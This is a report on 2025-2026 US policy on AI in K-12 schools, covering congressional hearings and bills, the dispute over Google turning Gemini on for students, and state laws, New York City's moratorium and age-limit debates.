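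The educational value of screen time is partly a matter of judgment. A student who spends three hours editing a video about the Civil War may learn a lot about editing and little about the war. Researchers can measure both kinds of learning, but they can't decide which one a history class should value.

The program would also have to rebuild some of what the government has cut. In February 2025, the administration canceled IES contracts it valued at about $900 million. Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, the top Democrat on the House education committee, said at a January 2026 hearing that cuts at IES and the closure of the technology office had made it harder to study AI's effects, according to K-12 Dive.

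Marten supported federal research for a simpler reason, so that each state and district would not have to build its own evidence. Outside the hearing, a report covered in October by Langreo (2026), in *We Need Research on AI in Schools. The Feds Should Fund It*, also called for federal funding. Mote's proposal is unusual in giving a medical research agency a central role. That makes sense for her questions about companions and development, but less sense for deciding which math tutor to buy.

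### How the administration promotes classroom AI

The administration was meanwhile encouraging schools to adopt AI. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, which set up the White House task force and called for more AI education and teacher training. It also created a competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. More than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered by late 2025, according to Legis1. Only about one American student in 11,000 had signed up, so the department's control over grants probably matters more than the competition.

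In July 2025, the department told schools that they could use existing federal grants for AI if they followed each program's rules. A rule that took effect on May 13, 2026, lets the department favor grant proposals that would help people understand AI or use it responsibly in schools.

A priority like this can add points to an application in a grant competition. For example, a district's tutoring proposal that scores 89 out of 100 but includes AI could receive four extra points and beat another district's proposal that scores 92. The rule adds no money, and it doesn't affect formula grants such as Title II-A, which districts receive without competing. Its wording could favor a careful trial of whether an AI tutor works as much as a plan to buy one, so its effect depends heavily on how the department applies it.

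The department also released preliminary AI guidance on March 24, 2026, and planned a fuller policy "playbook" for June. Guidance can help districts write their own rules but can't compel companies to change their products.

In August, McMahon was still defending classroom AI, saying it could transform learning, although evidence of its effectiveness remained limited, according to *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?* (Smith, 2026). The article notes that the department was asking for "guardrails" without defining them. The witnesses in June had at least used the word for specific measures, such as Delaware's product reviews and Mote's controls on companion chatbots.

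### The House hearings

The parties had already disagreed over regulation at House hearings earlier in the year. In January, Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House education committee, warned against rushing into "sweeping new rules and regulations". Scott wanted Congress to take an active role in regulating AI. Members of both parties worried about students' data and about students relying too much on AI.

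The witnesses suggested some middle ground. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, wanted companies to disclose whether their products draw on research into learning, whether anyone has tested them for bias, and how they protect children. Adeel Khan, the founder of MagicSchool AI, also supported shared standards and said the federal government could help most by protecting children and paying for teacher training, evidence and advice on buying. His company sells AI tools to schools, so it would benefit if federal money helped districts adopt them.

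The February hearing concentrated on teachers. Its chair, California Republican Kevin Kiley, cited a Walton Family Foundation report that 60% of public school teachers had used an AI tool for work in 2024-25. That is well below the 85% that Blunt Rochester gave in June for much the same measure. *Opening Statement of Rep. Kevin Kiley* (Kiley, 2026) describes both the time AI could save teachers and the challenges of such rapid change.

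The Senate hearing therefore mostly covered issues that had been raised before. The bipartisan request to the GAO was the most concrete new step, because it should produce new information whether or not the parties agree on a law.

### Bills to teach about AI and bills to limit it

Congress has two kinds of bills on AI and young people. Some would help schools teach students how AI works and how to use it well, and others would restrict products or what companies can do with children's data.

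| Bill | What it would do | Latest action reported |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Support states in developing academic standards for AI | Introduced in September 2025 |
| LIFT AI Act | Fund AI literacy materials and teacher training through the NSF | Introduced in September 2025 |
| H.R. 8747 | Leave AI literacy curricula to states and districts, and fund teacher training | Introduced in 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |
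| COPPA 2.0 | Extend online privacy protections to teenagers under 17 | Passed the Senate in March 2026 |

The RAISE Act, a bill by Blunt Rochester and Husted, came up around the hearing. Cassidy is also a sponsor, which helps its chances because he largely controls which bills the HELP Committee considers. A state that used the bill's support might expect ninth graders to explain why a chatbot can invent a source, but the bill would not stop a school from giving first graders a chatbot.

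The LIFT AI Act, from New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., would have the NSF award competitive grants to universities and nonprofits to develop lessons, teacher training and ways of measuring AI literacy. The bill's definition of AI literacy includes interpreting AI's output critically, so the lessons could help with cognitive surrender if they work.

Florida Republican Randy Fine sponsored H.R. 8747, the K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act. According to Legis1, the bill would give states and districts authority over AI literacy curricula. They largely have that authority already, so the bill's main effect would come from its funding for teacher training.

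In June, Legis1 mentioned no votes on any of the three teaching bills. The two restrictive bills had advanced further, although teaching children about AI would seem less controversial. Protecting children from companion chatbots and data collection has strong support in both parties and requires little new federal spending. Education Week (2025) reported that Cassidy introduced another bill on safeguards for students in the same week as the GUARD Act. Experts told the newspaper that the GUARD Act might complicate schools' use of chatbots for career or mental health counseling.

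Neither kind of bill covers most of what the witnesses discussed. A school could teach excellent lessons about AI and still buy an AI math tutor that doesn't work, and a ban on AI companions would not affect that purchase. Congress had still not passed AI rules for schools in late July, when Turner (2026) described 98 teenagers meeting in Boston to write their own. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

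### The senators' letter to Google

Individual senators also tried to pressure Google directly. In August 2026, the company turned on its Gemini chatbot by default for many K-12 student accounts, according to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney works for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which had rated the chatbot "High Risk" for children. Gemini had previously been off unless school administrators turned it on, but now administrators who didn't want it had to notice the change and turn it off.

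Schools already use Google's education products under contract, so Gemini reached students through software their districts had approved, without the new purchase that normally prompts a review. A rule that applied only to new purchases would not cover a change like this.

On October 21, Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent Google chief executive Sundar Pichai nine questions and asked for answers by November 2, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026). *美國參議員質疑 Google 校園 AI 恐影響學童身心發展* (吳, 2026) describes the questions in more detail. The senators cited a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that some students had become emotionally and academically dependent on AI and that Google's own researchers had warned of harm to children.

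They asked what Google knew about these risks, why AI features were on by default, and how much the company spent on marketing AI to schools. They also asked whether its classroom tools had ever encouraged minors to do something harmful, fostered emotional dependence, or missed signs of suicidal thoughts.

Google responded in a public statement that it works with educators and leaves decisions about using its products to teachers and administrators. It also said that Gemini has safeguards against acting like a companion, and that its training keeps it from agreeing with false beliefs. Reviewers could test that last claim with prompts like Delaware's. As 吳 reports it, the statement includes no failure rate or marketing figure. Neither senator appears to have published a formal answer to the nine questions by early December.

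On November 3, the day after the deadline, ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported that students could not use Google Search through their school accounts unless their school system also gave them access to AI tools. This was hard to reconcile with Google's statement that schools make the decisions.

Google soon clarified that schools could turn off the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but students would still see AI-generated features, such as summaries, in the search results, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026).

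Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey demanded on November 9 that Google reverse the policy. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* reported his argument that the company should not use its dominance in school technology to force AI on students. Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's software, make up about 59% of devices in American schools, so leaving Google would be expensive for many districts.

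By December 1, opposition was growing among district leaders as well as policymakers, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reported the same day that Democratic lawmakers had asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate whether Google was breaking competition law. Parents from eight states also sued that day for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). If granted, the order would be legally binding on Google, unlike a senator's letter.

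## Age limits and other rules set by states and school districts

At least 11 states have enacted a comprehensive policy on AI in schools, according to Education Week's tracker *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), last updated on November 16, 2026.

Other counts measure different things. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) also gives 11, but those are bills that became law in this year's sessions by June 10, at least two of them from Utah. Ortiz (2026), in *AI in K-12 Education*, counted 24 states in May by including resolutions, which are often nonbinding, and laws passed since 2025.

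The rules mostly require each district to have an AI policy, restrict use by age, reserve teaching for humans, let families opt out, or combine these measures. The examples below come from the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), the Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) and the California Legislature's *AB 2148*.

| What the rule does | Example | Its wording | Start |
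|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a local policy | Oklahoma SB 1734 | School boards must "adopt and maintain a policy governing the use of artificial intelligence" | Policies due before the 2027-28 school year |
| Restricts use by age | Utah HB 273 | For kindergarten to grade 3, "prohibiting all screen-time in the classroom", with exceptions | July 1, 2026, with local policies due before July 1, 2027 |
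| Reserves teaching for humans | California AB 2148 | School employees and contractors "mean a natural person" | January 1, 2027 |
| Lets families opt out | Oklahoma SB 1734 | A parent "may provide written notice opting the student out" | July 1, 2026 |

### How the state laws work

A state law can require districts to adopt an AI policy but leave most of its content up to them. Ohio gave every district until July 1, 2026 to adopt one, according to Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. Two neighboring districts could both comply even if one encouraged chatbots and the other banned them. Such laws may also change little in many places, since 79% of districts in a survey Mote cited already had formal AI guidelines. Maryland's new law goes further by requiring each school system to appoint an AI coordinator and the state to offer teachers paid training.

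Under Oklahoma's more specific law, AI can't be the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement, and a school employee must review what an AI tool produces before anyone uses it in instruction or feedback. A teacher can easily do this for a quiz drafted with a chatbot before class, but not for the hypothetical algebra tutor. If 25 students each send ten messages in a 50-minute lesson, the teacher would have to approve a reply every 12 seconds. Schools will have to give up live tutors or interpret "review" loosely, unless the state board of education settles the question in its rules.

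Oklahoma districts must also give parents a list, at least once a year, of every AI tool in use, its vendor, its purpose, the kinds of data it collects and how far the district shares that data. Without the list, few parents would know what to opt out of. But the districts may have as much trouble as some in Delaware did in finding out how products handle student data. A student who opts out must still get the core lesson without a penalty, so the teacher needs a second version of any activity that depends on AI. The opt-out doesn't cover a teacher's use of AI to plan the lesson.

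Utah comes closest to a statewide age limit, though its law restricts screen time rather than AI specifically. The law defines screen time as using a device in class without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher. A second grader working alone with reading-tutor software would break the rule, but a teacher could put a chatbot's answer on the board and discuss it with the class. Districts may adopt an amended version of the state's model policy, and the model applies by default in any district that adopts nothing.

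The same law requires the state to write a model AI policy. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) described Utah as banning the use of AI to grade student work, but the law bars educators only from using generative AI to grade "independently". A teacher could still look at a grade suggested by AI before deciding.

None of the enacted laws that FutureEd describes bars AI itself below a certain grade. Florida's Senate voted 37–1 for a bill that would have restricted AI teaching tools before sixth grade, but the bill died in the House. New York lawmakers have proposed prohibiting most classroom AI before high school.

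### California's requirement that school staff be human

AB 2148, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks after the Senate hearing, adds a definition to California's Education Code under which teachers, counselors, nurses, principals and other school employees must be natural persons, the legal term for human beings. A district therefore can't appoint a chatbot where the code calls for a teacher, although the bill doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". It passed both houses with no votes against it, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026).

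The first version was much stronger. It would have protected school and college staff from punishment for refusing to use educational technology, required an easy way to turn the technology off, and barred employers from disciplining staff based on AI-generated information. Legislators dropped all these provisions after objections that they could disrupt attendance systems, grading platforms and support for students with disabilities. The California Senate Committee on Education's *Elementary and secondary education* (2026) describes what remained as mainly a statement of intent and says schools are expected to keep using technology to support teachers.

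The law therefore allows many arrangements between replacing a teacher and supplementing one. A school could seat 60 students in front of an AI tutor with one adult in the room and satisfy the definition, though class-size rules might prevent it. Idaho's new law addresses replacement more directly by requiring that no AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher", Stateline reports. That could also be hard to enforce, because a district that cuts teaching jobs in the year it buys an AI tutor can attribute the cuts to its budget.

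### New York City's moratorium

New York City has the strictest age limit of any large American school system. On September 2, 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a moratorium for the 2026-27 school year on student use of generative AI from 2-K (the city's program for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also prohibited companion chatbots in every grade.

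The city is turning off the generative AI features in roughly 38 educational products on school-issued devices, Klein reported. If a vendor can't separate those features, the city will remove the whole product. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Education Week that switching off generative AI across whole schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because companies are adding it to so many tools.

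High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and risks, and its effect on careers. Up to 50,000 of them may also join one of five pilots, in no more than five classes per school and under a trained teacher's direct supervision.

| Pilot | What students do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyze texts and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Explain their reasoning in math, with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
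| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI solutions to community problems | One class period a week |

The city's figures imply that it has roughly 300,000 high school students, so about one in six could take part. Even over a 36-week year, a student would use Quill for at most nine hours.

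The policy has three main exceptions. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individualized education programs (IEPs) or in their 504 plans, which set out accommodations under a separate disability law. Students learning English keep the tools they need, and students in career programs such as computer science may use AI that the coursework requires. Teachers can plan lessons with AI, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* rules out using it for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding whether a student moves up a grade.

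The screen limits announced with the moratorium bar individual screen time through second grade, but the caps of 30 minutes a day for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for grades 6 to 8 are only recommendations. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of parents wary of AI in schools, told Klein that schools could easily ignore the caps. She also objected to testing AI on high school students before the city had proper safeguards.

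Mamdani told reporters that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary or middle school students, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The Duval County study of Amira's reading tutor, which Amira didn't commission, is a counterexample, at least for second graders. The moratorium affects Amira's products, so New York may be restricting second graders' use of a product with better evidence than most of what schools buy. It is unclear how much of the tutor the city will leave in place.

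The city plans to use the year to study AI, but it has made the moratorium's effects hard to measure. Every school through eighth grade stopped using AI at the same time, so the city has no similar classrooms to compare them with. High schools apply for the pilots, and those that apply may have more enthusiastic teachers. A lottery among the applicants would be a simple way to fix this. A coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and outside experts will recommend what to do next, but its report is due in April 2027, before the school year ends.

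The announcement also promises an "exhaustive" review of every technology tool, including evidence that it helps students learn. According to Samuels, the city currently reviews tools only for data privacy and security and has yet to build up the capacity to judge bias and effectiveness.

Los Angeles, the second-largest district, restricted generative AI for all students, including high schoolers, in 2026-27. Students aged 13 or older could previously use approved tools after taking a digital citizenship course, K-12 Dive reported. Some districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have made smaller changes, blocking or limiting tools such as ChatGPT, according to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026).

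Norway banned generative AI in primary schools in June, three months before New York City acted (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). Norwegian students normally finish primary school at about age 13, roughly a year younger than American students finish eighth grade. Norway's ban covers the whole country, while New York's moratorium no longer applies to students whose families move from the city to a suburb.

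### The argument over age limits

Supporters of age limits argue that children need to learn to reason before they use a tool that can do it for them. Robert Carroll, a New York assemblymember who introduced one of the state's bills, uses AI in his own work and believes technology can help students with dyslexia, which he had as a child. But he told Stateline that a tool suitable for adults may not suit children who "have yet to master skills". A seven-year-old, unlike a student who can already write a paragraph, usually can't tell when a chatbot has written a poor one.

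Relationships are the other main reason. Half of the students who answered the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey reported that classroom AI had weakened their connection with their teachers. Young children also learn to take turns, disagree and ask for help by practicing with other people.

In May 2026, the American Federation of Teachers called for limits on AI in the early grades. AI companies are funding the union's training academy, so this position is some evidence that their money hasn't made the union agree with them.

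Mote named the highest age when she told Senator Murphy that brain development would favor a threshold of 25. That limit would exclude every K-12 student, so her remark makes more sense as a comment on consumer chatbots than as a proposal for schools.

Research gives limited support to a cutoff at eighth grade. The clearest evidence of harm comes from the Turkish trial, whose high school students were older than the children New York is protecting. American studies of younger students found gains from some tools and no overall improvement from others. None of these studies compared the same tool across a wide range of ages and found that it harmed younger children more. The case for an age limit therefore depends mostly on caution about long-term effects that nobody has measured.

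The lack of evidence is a respectable reason for a temporary limit. *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* (Wickham, 2026) reports that Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a California think tank, argued for slowing down on these grounds. But the lack of evidence also makes it hard to defend any particular grade as the right one. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told Stateline that documents promoting AI literacy and documents announcing moratoriums are both based on far more guesswork than evidence.

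In her written testimony, Mote opposed "categorical bans" and limits based only on hours. She argued that they can take away text-to-speech, screen readers and software that adjusts to a student's pace, which matter most to the one in five children with learning disabilities or attention problems. She also argued that well-designed software is especially good at providing repeated practice in decoding, or turning letters into sounds. Children learn to decode in the early grades, where the limits are usually strictest.

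Both New York City and Utah exempt technology in a student's IEP or 504 plan, which answers much of the objection about disabilities. A ban on generative AI needn't cover ordinary decoding software either. But the exemption works best for children whose needs their school has already recognized. About 15% of American public school students have an IEP for any disability, so some of the children in Mote's one in five probably have no formal plan. A third grader with undiagnosed dyslexia could lose a helpful tool while her parents wait months for an evaluation. New York also allows some accessibility tools outside formal plans, which should help if teachers know about it.

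Mote also objected that restrictions leave students less prepared for a world full of technology. Jean-Claude Brizard, who leads Digital Promise, made a similar argument about New York. He told Klein that children in wealthier families would learn to use AI anyway, while poor children would fall behind. That argument holds only if early access helps, and a child who uses a chatbot at home mainly to finish homework may learn less math than a classmate without one.

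A student who can't use AI at school until ninth grade still has four years to learn to use it before graduating. The teaching in those years probably matters more than the ban. Outside the pilots and career programs, New York guarantees high school students only 90 minutes of lessons on AI, which is little time to practice finding a chatbot's mistakes.

### Phones and homework

A district controls its own laptops, accounts and network, but not students' phones after school. Los Angeles's restriction applies only to district devices. Noelle Ellerson Ng of the School Superintendents Association told Stateline that every school is "one personal device away" from AI.

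Under New York's moratorium, a seventh grader who is stuck on an equation can't ask a school-approved AI tutor for a hint, though she can still copy the answer from a public chatbot at home. The moratorium may make copying more likely if she would otherwise have used the tutor. Schools could respond by moving more graded writing and problem solving into class, where teachers can watch students work. That would do more to ensure students practice reasoning than blocking websites alone, but it would leave less time for other teaching.

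A school ban can't determine how much AI a child uses overall, but it can still be worthwhile if a district wants to keep six or seven hours a day for books, discussion and time with other children.

### Public opinion

In *Poll*, Gardenswartz (2026) reported for Scripps News on August 25 that a growing majority of US voters were concerned about AI's effect on learning, and that Americans wanted stronger rules for AI in schools. These findings don't settle the argument over age limits, because a voter who wants better privacy protection and one who wants no chatbots before high school both favor stronger rules.

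In the Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 70% of teachers were concerned that using AI was keeping students from learning important skills. Some candidates for office evidently thought strict limits would win votes too. Before Chicago's school board election in November, about half of the candidates had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms, according to Sequeira.

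### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2025), raised the question of whether states may make such rules. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers a problem. It also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

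An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to sue and persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress could also pass a statute that overrides state laws.

School AI rules would be unusually hard for the federal government to challenge. A state that decides which software its own schools use is acting partly as a customer, and courts give states more freedom in that role than when they regulate private companies. New York City's moratorium isn't a state law at all. The White House also said it wouldn't challenge state laws that protect children, and most legislators would describe limits on classroom AI that way.

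The threat to funding is harder to dismiss, because a state could lose broadband money over an AI law that has nothing to do with schools, such as one on hiring, and the loss could still affect its schools. But the administration might have to show in court that Congress allowed it to make the grants depend on a state's AI laws.

By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. Instead, it was urging Congress to override state laws, and members of both parties had sharply criticized a bipartisan draft in the House. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including many from Republicans. Oklahoma, where Republicans control the legislature, enacted its classroom law five months after Trump signed the order.
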